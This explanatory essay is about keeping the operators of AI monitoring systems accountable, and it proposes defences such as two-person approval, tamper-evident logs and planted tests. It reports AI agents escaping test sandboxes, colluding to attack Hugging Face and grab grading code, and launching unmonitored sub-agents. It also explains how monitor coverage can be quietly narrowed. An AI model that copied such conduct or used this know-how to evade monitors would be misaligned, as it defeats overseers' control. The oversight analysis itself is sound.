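# Keeping the humans who control AI monitoring systems accountable

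## What AI monitors are and who controls them

An AI monitor is a system, often itself an AI model, that checks the inputs, outputs or actions of AI systems and blocks, flags or records anything that breaks a rule. The rule may forbid helping to build a weapon, trying to break into a computer, or deleting someone else's files. AI companies run monitors on the public's conversations with chatbots, on the businesses that build products with their models, and on the AI agents that work inside the companies. Agents are models that carry out tasks in many steps, running commands and using other software. Governments that use AI can run their own monitors.

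People decide what a monitor examines, whom it skips and what happens when it raises an alarm. The operator is the organization that runs the monitor, together with the people in it who can change the monitor's settings. At the leading AI companies, the operator is usually part of the same firm as the agents, staff and managers it monitors. The firm can therefore weaken its own monitor, and outsiders may have no way to notice.

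### Three common kinds of monitor

A blocking classifier is a model that sorts an AI system's text or actions into permitted and forbidden while the system is running, so that forbidden ones can be stopped. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built one for its test environments in August 2026, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). When a model tries to break out of the environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier stops the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

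Other monitors review stored records after the event, which engineers call offline or asynchronous monitoring. They can examine many requests together and so detect a campaign whose individual steps look harmless. Anthropic caught several attacks on its customers only this way, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's assessment of the dangers of its own models. However, offline monitoring comes too late to prevent irreversible damage.

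Human review comes last, because reviewers are slow and there are few of them. They look at what the automated monitors have flagged and decide whether it matters. They also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags on flawed training environments, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### One record, from flag to decision

Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update: Claude Mythos Preview* describes how the company reviews its own staff's use of AI agents, in enough detail to trace a record through the system. Suppose an employee asks a coding agent to free up space on a shared computing cluster, and the agent deletes jobs that belong to other people.

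The company must first store the request, the agent's written reasoning and the commands it ran. Two AI monitors then review this record. An outputs-only monitor reads what the agent wrote, and for the most common agent software it covers every output that contains extended reasoning. A full-record monitor also reads the request. It covers everything the outputs-only monitor flags, a 25% sample of the steps in which agents running that software act, and much smaller samples of other traffic.

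Each monitor flags roughly 1% of the ordinary traffic it examines, far more than people could read. A second automated stage discards 95% of the full-record monitor's flags, leaving about one in every 2,000 exchanges examined, and software summarizes the rest. Researchers read around 50 cases a week. If one of them finds the deletion worrying, it goes onto the company's internal chat, where staff consider how much effort to put into investigating it. They may restore the jobs, search for similar cases, add a block, change the training of later models or tell the public. Anthropic wrote that it is more likely to put a full team on a major problem, and less likely to look into rare failures with no clear path to serious harm.

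The record might never get that far. In two real cases, Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of jobs and a monitor flagged the deletions, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because Anthropic had designed it for more serious dangers. Anthropic also had not evaluated how well its investigations work once they begin.

### The points at which people hold control

At each step of that path somebody has made a choice, and somebody can change it.

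| Control point | What a person decides |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Which AI activity the monitor examines, and what share of it |
| Exemptions | Which users, staff or traffic the monitor skips |
| Alert thresholds | How suspicious a record must look before it raises a flag or reaches a person |
| Logs | What the system stores, for how long, and who can alter or delete it |
| Access to results | Who reads the flags, and who outside the team learns of them |
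| Response | Whether anyone stops the task, investigates, repairs the damage or informs outsiders |

Coverage is the share of AI activity that a monitor examines. The rates that ai.rud.is lists for Anthropic's internal traffic in mid-2026 range from all of one kind of agent output to 0.02% of leftover traffic. Even a low sampling rate can catch part of a long task, because each step is another chance of selection. If the system picks steps independently at a rate *r*, the chance that it picks at least one of *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. At a rate of 25%, it has a 94% chance of picking at least one step of a ten-step task. At 0.2%, that chance is only 18% even for a hundred-step task, and the chance of picking a single harmful step is one in 500. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. Whoever sets *r* for a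 given kind of traffic largely determines what the company can find out about it.

An exemption is a setting or rule that takes some users, staff or traffic out of a monitor's coverage. Many exemptions have a good reason. For example, Anthropic gives outside security testers and some early partners models with reduced safeguards, because nobody can measure what a model can do while a classifier keeps stopping it. Exemptions become a problem when they stay in place after they are no longer needed, or when nobody keeps a list of who has one.

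A monitor with a more sensitive threshold misses fewer harmful cases but produces more flags for people to read. In one of Anthropic's tests, the outputs-only monitor flagged 72% of artificially written samples of harmful reasoning and 1.2% of ordinary traffic, and a more sensitive setting would raise both numbers. Anthropic also wrote that it regularly changes the filters in the second stage without measuring whether the new version misses more. An employee can therefore greatly reduce what a monitor catches without doing anything that looks like turning it off.

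Without logs, nobody can reconstruct what a monitor missed. For eleven months, one setting at Anthropic turned off a biological-weapons classifier for outside contractors, along with the record of what it would have flagged. Anthropic also writes the rules its monitors enforce. Its *Voluntary Commitments* mentions regular updates to both its usage policy and its detection methods.

### Disabled, captured or put to secondary use

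People can make a monitor fail through disabling, capture or secondary use. They disable it by switching it off or by narrowing it until it no longer examines what it was set up to examine. Capture occurs when an operator or overseer consistently serves those it should check instead of the public. Secondary use means using a monitor, or what it records, for a purpose other than its original one.

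Tamarack, an invented AI company, has an AI model review the stored records of all its internal agents. Two weeks before a product launch, the review is slowing down the training cluster, so an infrastructure manager exempts the cluster and sets no end date. This disables the monitor where Tamarack's most powerful agents work, but the monitor's status page stays green because it covers only the traffic that still arrives.

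A monitoring team can be captured even if the manager never touches the settings. Suppose the team reports to the head of research, whose agents cause most of the flags and whose launch dates determine the team's bonuses. The reviewers open every flag, but over a year they learn, without being told to, to close the ones from the flagship project as false alarms.

Secondary use can occur even when the monitor works well and its reviewers do their jobs well. Suppose a newspaper prints a story about safety complaints at Tamarack. The legal department then searches the monitor's records for anyone who used the words in the story. Those records contain everything employees have typed to their agents.

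An inspector would have to look in a different place for each failure. Disabling the monitor leaves a gap in the records. Capture leaves complete records with an odd pattern of closed flags. The legal department's search shows up only in a log of who opened the records, if Tamarack keeps one. One failure can also lead to another. Engineers who have seen a colleague exposed through the monitor have a reason to ask for exemptions, which a captured team has a reason to grant.

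### The monitored, the operator and the overseer

Tamarack so far has only two parties, the monitored and the operator. The monitored are the AI agents and the people who use them, both employees and outsiders. Outsiders can be the main target. For example, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) assigns labels to the groups Anthropic has observed abusing its models. The operator runs the monitor. Tamarack lacks an overseer, a person or body that checks whether the operator runs the monitor as promised. An overseer could be an inspector general inside a government agency or an outside evaluator working inside an AI company.

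Much writing on AI uses "oversight" to mean something closer to the operator's job. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. They separate the layer where the AI does its task from the one where people oversee it, and allow for several oversight layers, up to compliance officers who enforce regulations and contracts. They warn that a badly designed arrangement makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which creates an illusion of control. This warning applies to every layer. For example, a board committee that receives a quarterly summary but cannot open the logs would be in that position.

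Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which is operational and takes place before or during a system's use, from oversight, which takes place afterwards or at the level of policy and governance. Under this distinction, the operator holds the settings, and the overseer examines how the operator has used them. They add that oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to some act of control, so an overseer who finds a bad exemption needs a way to get it removed.

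### Who guards the guardians

Adding an overseer moves the problem up a level. Tamarack's overseer could be lazy or hope for a job at Tamarack, and so could a second overseer who watches the first. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards a husband sets over his wife. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz contrasted Juvenal with Plato, whose *Republic* has a speaker who finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. If Juvenal is right, each level of guardians needs another above it, and no society can supply an endless number of guardians.

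Economic models often let players choose only among legal strategies. Hurwicz added the illegal ones and called the result the true game. A player's true set of strategies is *S* = *L* ∪ *I*, where *L* holds the legal strategies and *I* the illegal ones. In the strong sense, enforcement succeeds when every illegal strategy is less attractive to the player than some legal one. For Tamarack's infrastructure manager, *L* includes asking for an exemption on the record and *I* includes adding one quietly. Enforcement works if adding one quietly reliably leaves the manager worse off, and it fails if nobody compares the settings with the approvals.

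That condition can be met without a final guardian who is beyond suspicion. Hurwicz imagined three guards. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Because the checks run in a circle, no fourth guard is needed. At an AI company, the monitoring team might check the agents, an outside evaluator might check the team, and a public auditor might check the evaluator. The company's own staff would complete the circle if they remained free to expose an auditor who had stopped checking.

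Hurwicz presented the circle only as a special case, and it relies on the large assumption that being watched makes a person honest. Three guards can watch one another and still agree to split the treasure. His lecture describes this kind of collusion in an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Higher judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation, and the arrests advanced those officials' careers.

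He put more weight on that kind of self-interest, on voters who can remove a corrupt official, and on people he called intervenors, whose own standards rule out corruption and who have the power to discourage it in others. An intervenor must be willing to act as well as able to. As thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, may ask for an outside review of the company's risk report but had not done so for the August 2026 edition. Manheim and Homewood observe that adding levels of review can make up for a reviewer's slips, but not for a lack of the understanding needed to recognize a failure. A circle of overseers therefore works when each one can see and understand enough to catch the next, and gains something by exposing it.

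### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI agents now do much of the work at leading AI companies. By mid-2026, Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Agents write some of the code for the systems that train, secure and monitor later models.

The same companies run most of the monitors over those agents. A former OpenAI employee warned in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* that such use went largely unmonitored. Anthropic's 2026 documents show that this is no longer true at Anthropic. OpenAI also has an internal monitoring system, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that the evaluation group METR found several new weaknesses in it. As monitoring has increased, the companies have also come to rely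 on it more. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misconduct as low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* gives one argument for that rating: a misbehaving model would probably try more than once, the monitors would cover many of the attempts, the company would detect at least one, and it would then act in time. Every step after the first depends on the operator's settings and decisions.

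Outsiders who want to check that reasoning also depend on the operator. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, though it removed nothing. Anthropic did use its right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which had a different subject. It left METR's conclusions visible but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers move faster.

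## How AI monitors have failed through the people who run them

Most of what outsiders know about failed AI monitors comes from the companies that run them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models up to mid-July 2026, describes two failures that began with how staff had set up a monitor. In one, a setting exempted tens of thousands of contractors from monitoring and also stopped the logs. In the other, an employee whom the monitors did not cover launched AI agents on a sensitive computing cluster. At OpenAI, the failure was in the response to a warning sign, which engineers saw in May 2026 but did not understand until July.

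### An exemption for 50,000 contractors

AI companies pay people to talk with their models and judge the answers, then use those judgments in training. Anthropic finds many of these people through outside vendors. In May 2025 it deployed its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

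The cause was a single flag, a software switch that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. If the logging had stayed on, a reviewer could have seen what the classifiers would have blocked and might have asked why nothing stopped the conversations. With both off, the raw transcripts were the only evidence left.

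The exemption also undercut a public claim by Anthropic. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) listed the manual vetting of users with classifier exemptions among its protections against biological weapons, but it was the vendors who had vetted the contractors. The claim can have been accurate only for the exemptions Anthropic knew about. The classifiers were supposed to stop individuals and small groups with limited resources. Anthropic later wrote that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even these people, and that such a person could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

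After finding the gap, Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had typed on the platforms during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from testers deliberately trying to draw out harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either peaceful or harmful ends.

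Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Here Anthropic assumes that a would-be attacker needs help over weeks. thezvi disagrees, arguing that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two steps, in which case a single conversation could make a substantial difference. The review also had a narrower weakness, which is that people read 92 transcripts out of a very large number and would not have seen any harmful conversation that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

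The gap also led Anthropic to revise its published estimate of its own risk. In February, it had rated the risk that its models would help someone make known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The people who wrote that assessment did not know about the exemption and had not considered the human-feedback platforms at all, so Anthropic corrected the rating to low in August, after people could have relied on it for six months. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely. thezvi agreed with this worry and added that such mistakes often last a long time and spread very widely before anyone notices.

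### Agents outside coverage

The second failure in the August report involved far fewer people. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster that held very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log this employee's AI use or cover it with its offline monitors. As ai.rud.is recounts, the agent followed old instructions that nobody had revisited and launched more agents that skipped the usual permission checks. The monitors did not cover those agents either. Staff found the agents because one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

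Anthropic's monitoring covered anywhere from a small fraction of one per cent of traffic to all of it, but it sampled none of this employee's traffic, so the chance of detection was zero however many steps the agents took. The gap grew without any further human decision, because each new agent launched by an unmonitored agent was also unmonitored.

Anthropic was lucky that the agent did damage people would notice. Other users of a cluster notice when their jobs disappear, but if the agent had quietly copied sensitive files instead, nobody would have had a reason to investigate. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

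Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. At the end of August, it said it was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. When it published the risk report, its offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of its most sensitive clusters.

Anthropic disclosed a larger gap in coverage the same summer. On July 30, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The tests took place in an outside company's environment, which someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its defenses and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. By its own account, that effort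 overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished.

Anthropic found the three incidents only because OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a sealed test environment, which prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, in the US House of Representatives, asks Anthropic which period and which models that review covered, and whether the company can now say there were no other incidents. The episode weakens the argument that Anthropic's monitors would probably catch a seriously misbehaving model at least once. thezvi made this point against the August report, arguing that these models had attacked real websites and the company did not notice until it went back to look.

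### Warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in

Good coverage and complete logs do not help if the people who see a warning do not understand it. In May 2026, OpenAI engineers saw traffic from AI agents that nobody had authorized. They understood its significance only in July, around the time OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's August investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unapproved message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. On July 19, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation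 settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

About two months passed between the first sighting and the break-in. An earlier investigation might not have prevented the attack, but it would have given OpenAI time to trace the traffic and tighten the isolation of its agents. OpenAI later disclosed details of the break-in, and Anthropic used them to build simulations for testing its own models.

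Anthropic's own handling of alerts failed because its staff were overloaded. Its models learn partly by practicing on automatically scored tasks, and a badly built task can teach a model to cheat. Automated monitors flag suspicious tasks for people to check, but by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing new tasks faster than its staff could vet them. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10% of those in use. Reviewers still wrongly dismissed some flags, and the company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing them.

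An outsider who only counted how many alerts reached a human could easily mistake either company's record for success. That count would include a flag that a reviewer opened and then mistakenly closed, and unauthorized traffic that engineers saw and left alone. To judge the response, an overseer has to compare what people decided about a warning with what later proved true.

### Were these accidents or abuse?

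One objection is that none of these failures involved corrupt or self-serving operators. Someone applied a flag too widely, nobody updated some old instructions, and busy engineers misjudged a signal. On this view, the companies need better engineering, and holding individuals accountable would address the wrong problem.

Much of the evidence supports the first half of this objection. Nothing published shows that anyone at either company intended these failures, and Anthropic's other mistakes make carelessness a plausible explanation. The August report describes misconfigured filters that let unwanted transcripts into the training data of several generations of models before anyone noticed. Anthropic also believed more than once that it had stopped its models' private reasoning from influencing their training scores, then found more cases where it had. A company that makes this many mistakes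 with no apparent benefit to anyone will sometimes make them in its monitors. Anthropic also disclosed its mistakes voluntarily, which a company hiding abuse would be less likely to do.

The second half of the objection is weaker, because someone could also use the same settings to avoid monitoring deliberately. A manager who wanted a group of users to escape review could extend an exemption to them, and if the exemption also stopped logging, there would be no log of its effects. An employee who wanted to run agents unobserved would benefit from being outside the monitoring system's coverage. Anthropic acknowledged that its internal monitoring could be disabled in some simple ways, and withheld the details from the public version of its report.

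Other people can also exploit a gap that an operator left by accident. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labeling vendors who had exploited a flaw in one of the same human-feedback platforms to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. These included Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. For about two weeks the contractors had access to that model with no biological classifier blocking its answers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and The Next Web reported that the contractors had not obtained customer data or model files. Nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic had left the flaw for them.

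The missing records make it hard to tell an accident from abuse afterwards. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why:

odds of abuse after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | abuse) ÷ P(evidence | accident)

In the cluster incident, the monitoring log would have been empty whether the employee made a mistake or wanted to avoid being watched, so the empty log doesn't make either explanation noticeably more likely. The deleted jobs are slight evidence of an accident, since someone trying to stay hidden would avoid such conspicuous damage. Beyond that, a judgment about the incident depends almost entirely on prior beliefs about the company and its staff.

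Each failure left a different kind of evidence, and none of it settles what the people involved intended.

| Failure | Control point | What remained | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor traffic at Anthropic | Exemption and logs | Raw transcripts of the conversations | Why the flag applied to contractors, and whether anyone knew |
| Agents on Anthropic's cluster | Coverage | The deleted jobs | What the agent was trying to do, and whether anyone wanted it unmonitored |
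| Unauthorized traffic at OpenAI | Response | The engineers' sighting in May | Whether they misread the traffic or chose not to pursue it |

Anthropic reviewed the contractor transcripts to test whether contractors had misused the models, but the transcripts don't record who set the flag. To find that out, an investigator would need a history of the setting showing who changed it, when, for what stated reason and with whose approval.

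When investigators have full records, they can study even a model's intentions. Anthropic has transcripts of the July incidents in which Claude reached real computer systems. Its researchers are rerunning the models with small changes to the test environment to learn whether the models knew their targets were real. They have preliminarily found that the models had been told the environment was simulated and may have interpreted signs of the real internet in ways that let them keep believing it. The company has no monitoring record with which to begin a similar analysis of the agent that deleted the jobs on its own cluster.

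Negligence falls between accident and abuse, and it does not require anyone to have intended the outcome. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). A charge of negligence could also apply to an operator that discovers a gap and leaves it open. Anthropic was initially unaware of its contractor gap, but it now knows that its coverage of sensitive clusters is incomplete. If a similar incident happens there, the company will find it harder to claim that it was unforeseen.

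The lack of published evidence of intent is only weakly reassuring, because the companies choose most of what they publish. Before releasing the August report, Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos 5 compare the section on misbehaving models with internal documents and messages. The model wrote that the section was candid and largely faithful, but that part of it was more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had entirely removed an incident that the model ranked among the most informative about how the company's models behave. METR's outside review of the section could not independently fill such gaps, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

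Anthropic argues that there is little risk of someone deliberately engineering a model to misbehave. thezvi doubts this, partly because someone could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much worse harm than they intended. ai.rud.is also points out that Anthropic does not claim its protections against model theft would stop sophisticated insiders. These insiders are the people best placed to know which settings a monitor depends on.

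Whether an engineer was careless or dishonest matters less for preventing an incident than for responding to one. Requiring a second person to approve every exemption can catch both careless and dishonest requests. After an incident, a careless engineer may need better tools, while a dishonest one may need to lose access. The operator can choose fairly between these responses only if it kept a record of who changed the setting.

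## Making it hard to switch off or narrow a monitor unnoticed

Some exemptions are legitimate, so a company needs a procedure that lets people switch off or narrow a monitor, but only in ways that somebody else will notice. The procedure has six steps, and each relies on the ones before it.

### A register of all AI activity

Tamarack, the invented company whose infrastructure manager exempted a training cluster, would start by listing its routes in a register. A route is any path by which people or software send work to a model, such as a coding tool, a vendor's rating platform, a test environment or a researcher's own script. The register lists each route's owner, the monitor that covers it, the share of records examined, where the logs go and any exemptions in force.

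The monitoring team cannot compile this list from its own data, which doesn't include traffic that never reaches the monitor. Tamarack has to count requests at the servers that run its models. If those servers handled 10 million requests last week and the registered routes account for 9.4 million, then the other 600,000 came through unregistered routes.

With the register, Tamarack can also apply the sampling formula, 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*, to each route to work out what its monitors are likely to find. If a monitor recognizes only 80% of the harmful records it examines, *r* becomes 0.8*r*. The rates in this table are invented, though some match Anthropic's.

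| Tamarack's route | Share examined | Records in the incident | Chance of examining at least one | Chance of recognizing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main coding agents | 25% | 3 | 58% | 49% |
| Other internal tools | 0.2% | 100 | 18% | 15% |
| Leftover traffic | 0.02% | 100 | 2% | 1.6% |
| Exempted cluster | 0% | Any number | 0% | 0% |

The last column is somewhat optimistic, since a monitor that misreads one record of an incident will often misread the others too. Low sampling rates matter in practice. According to ai.rud.is, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in a kind of traffic of which the company sampled 0.2%.

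Tamarack can also calculate the rate it needs from the chance of detection it wants. To examine at least one record of an incident with probability *p*, it needs a rate of *r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of records in the incident. A 90% chance requires a rate of 2.3% if the incident has 100 records and 54% if it has three. If owners have to write down the smallest incident a route should catch, they can't choose a low rate without admitting which incidents it is likely to miss.

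Building the register takes mostly staff time, and it is the cheapest way to find a forgotten platform. The register also goes out of date fastest, because employees set up new tools every week and agents can launch other agents. Tamarack can slow this by having its servers reject any request that lacks the label of a registered route.

### Two approvers and an end date for every exemption

Anyone at Tamarack who wants an exemption files a request that states which traffic it covers, the reason and an end date. A second person then approves or refuses it. This person should work outside the requester's chain of command, since a colleague working toward the same launch date has little reason to refuse. On the end date, software removes the exemption unless somebody has filed a new request. An exemption from blocking should always leave logging on, because Anthropic's contractor gap went unnoticed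 when one flag turned off both blocking and logging.

The same rule has to apply to less obvious changes, such as a lower sampling rate, a higher alert threshold, a new filter or a reworded instruction to an AI monitor. Engineers call this change control. Before anyone approves a change, the team runs the old and new versions on the same stored set of known violations, so the approver can see how many more the new version misses.

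AI companies already use similar controls elsewhere. ai.rud.is reports that at Anthropic, two people must approve access to model weights, the files that make up a trained model, and holders of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Anthropic also applied strict change control to its training tasks in spring 2026. After a month-long freeze, each repaired task needed new certification before it could enter another training run.

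The main drawback of requiring a second signature is delay. If a faulty monitor is blocking an urgent repair at three in the morning, the engineer can't wait for someone else to sign. Tamarack could let one person act alone in an emergency if the exemption ends within a day and another team is notified automatically.

A second approver will catch careless requests and most dishonest ones, but not those made with the approver's cooperation. The control also weakens as approvers get used to saying yes. If they approve nearly everything within seconds, or renew the same exemption six times, they are no longer really reviewing the requests.

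### What police body cameras show about discretion

Trials of police body cameras give some evidence on what happens when the people being monitored control the switch. *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) analyzed ten randomized trials with 2,122 officers in eight police departments. Each week, the researchers randomly assigned shifts to have cameras or not, for a total of 4,915 shifts. On shifts with cameras, officers were supposed to record every encounter with the public from the moment they left the car, and to tell people they were recording.

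On average across the ten trials, cameras made no difference to how often officers used force. The researchers then grouped the sites by how well officers had followed the protocol, an analysis they had planned in advance.

| What officers did | Sites | Use of force on camera shifts, compared with shifts without cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the protocol on all shifts | 3 | 37% lower |
| Chose when to record on camera shifts, but left cameras off on the other shifts as required | 3 | 71% higher |
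| Used cameras at their own discretion on all shifts | 4 | No difference |

Both the decrease and the increase were statistically significant, but each rests on only three sites, and two of the three compliant sites had fewer than 25 frontline officers each. Cameras were assigned to shifts at random, but departments' compliance with the protocol was not random, so the compliant departments may have differed in other ways that made cameras work better there.

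The data on use of force also came from officers' own reports. Ariel and colleagues assumed that officers underreported force equally on both kinds of shift. If officers instead reported more fully when footage existed, part of the 71% increase would reflect fuller reporting, not more force. The researchers could not establish what caused the increase, but they suspected that officers switched cameras on when an encounter was already turning violent, and that switching them on made some people more aggressive.

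The same equipment was associated with less force where officers had to use it, and with no change or more force where they could choose whether to use it. This pattern supports not letting the people a monitor watches switch it off. Neither percentage carries over to an AI company, because an AI agent's user is in a different position from an officer facing a suspect.

### Logs that nobody can quietly edit

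Approvals are of little use if the person who made a change can later alter the record of it. Tamarack should give its logs to a team that reports to a different executive and does not run the monitor. The monitoring team can read and add entries but cannot alter or delete them. The logs should cover changes to the monitor's settings as well as AI activity.

Engineers can make such a log tamper-evident with a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the text. In a chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the previous fingerprint:

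*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Suppose the infrastructure manager goes back to entry 500 and adds an end date that the exemption never had. The stored fingerprint of entry 500 no longer matches its text. If the manager recalculates that fingerprint, entry 501 stops matching, and so on to the end of the log. Someone with control of the whole log could recalculate every entry, so the log team sends the newest fingerprint each day to someone outside the company, such as its accounting firm. A rewritten log will not match the fingerprints already sent.

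This method detects edits, deletions and backdated approvals, but not records that the system never wrote, so the next step is an alarm for missing records.

Storing logs costs money, and a complete record of what employees and agents do also attracts thieves. Access to it tends to widen over time, for example when an engineer receives administrator rights during an outage and keeps them afterwards. Anthropic spent part of 2026 cutting the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and access to a log store needs similar cuts. Logs can also become unreadable when software changes or disappear when a retention period ends. A good test is to pick an old exemption at random every few months and ask the log team to reconstruct its history from request to removal.

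### An alarm when records stop arriving

An alarm can catch what Tamarack's green status page missed only if it uses an independent count of how many records should have arrived. Tamarack can get that count from the model servers and send the alarm to the log team as well as the monitoring team.

Suppose a route carries 40,000 records an hour and the registered sampling rate is 25%. The monitor should receive about 10,000 records an hour, and chance will rarely move that number by more than about 200. If somebody exempts a tenth of the traffic, the number drops to 9,000, and the alarm can go off within the hour. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the monitor should receive about 80 records an hour, and the same exemption lowers that to 72, which looks like ordinary variation. Over a whole day, however, it lowers the total from 1,920 to about 1,730, a drop that would almost never happen by chance.

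Ariel and colleagues used a simple version of this idea when they counted any camera shift without footage as a breach of the protocol, since an officer on duty would almost certainly have met somebody. Tamarack could similarly set an alarm to go off when a monitor receives its normal traffic but raises no flags all day.

The alarm takes few resources to run, but outages and holidays will set it off, and people mute alarms that are often wrong. A badly chosen baseline is harder to notice. If the alarm compares each week with the previous one and ignores changes under 5%, somebody could narrow coverage by 2% a week without setting it off, leaving 35% of the original coverage after a year. Tamarack should compare the traffic with the fixed rate in the register, which nobody can change without a second approver.

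### Planted tests on every route

A monitor may receive every record it should and still miss a violation, or a reviewer may close the flag without reading it. Planted tests check both detection and review. A tester from outside the monitoring team has an agent break a rule harmlessly, for example by deleting dummy jobs from an account that appears to belong to someone else. The tester records the test in a sealed list beforehand, then waits to see whether a person reports the violation. Afterwards, the tester tells the reviewers it was a test so that they don't keep investigating it.

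The test should count as passed only if a person reports the planted item. A test that checked only the first monitor would not have revealed the later filter that discarded the flags on Claude Mythos Preview's job deletions.

Even a working monitor misses some plants, while a dead route misses all of them. If past tests show that a working monitor catches 80%, the chance that it misses five in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If Tamarack thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance the route was dead, by Bayes' rule that chance rises to 56% after three misses in a row and to 97% after five. Three misses therefore justify checking the settings, and after five the company should treat the route as unmonitored until someone shows otherwise.

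How often to test depends on cost. With weekly tests, a route could be dead for five weeks before the fifth miss. Daily tests would cut this to five days. Testing many routes frequently also produces false alarms. If Tamarack tests 40 working routes every week, it should expect a run of five misses by chance about once every two years.

Partial failures take more tests to detect. If a monitor's catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, no single week's results will look alarming. But over 20 tests, a monitor that still had an 80% catch rate would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of catching ten or fewer.

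Routes with low sampling rates need a different method. At a rate of 0.2%, Tamarack would have to plant about 1,500 violations to have a 95% chance that the monitor examines at least one. The tester can instead put a planted violation directly into the sample. This tests the monitor and the reviewers but not the sampling, which the alarm for missing records has to check.

Planted tests lose their value when reviewers learn to recognize them. If every test uses the same dummy account on a Tuesday morning, the team's score will stay high while its real performance falls. Testers should vary the tests and stop using any that reviewers say they recognized. Planted tests also cover only failures that somebody has already imagined. To find others, a company needs people who look for new ways to attack the monitoring system. A METR employee did this at Anthropic for three weeks in early 2026 and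 found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

### Rahman's answer to who monitors the monitor

Planted tests also give human reviewers a reason to do their work. The economist David Rahman analyzed this in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012). His 2010 working paper of the same title begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who is too busy to check the till herself, so she employs Bob to check each night that the money in it matches the bills. If she pays Bob a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without looking, and a bonus for reporting no mismatch has the same flaw. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but he has no reason to count the money either.

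In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

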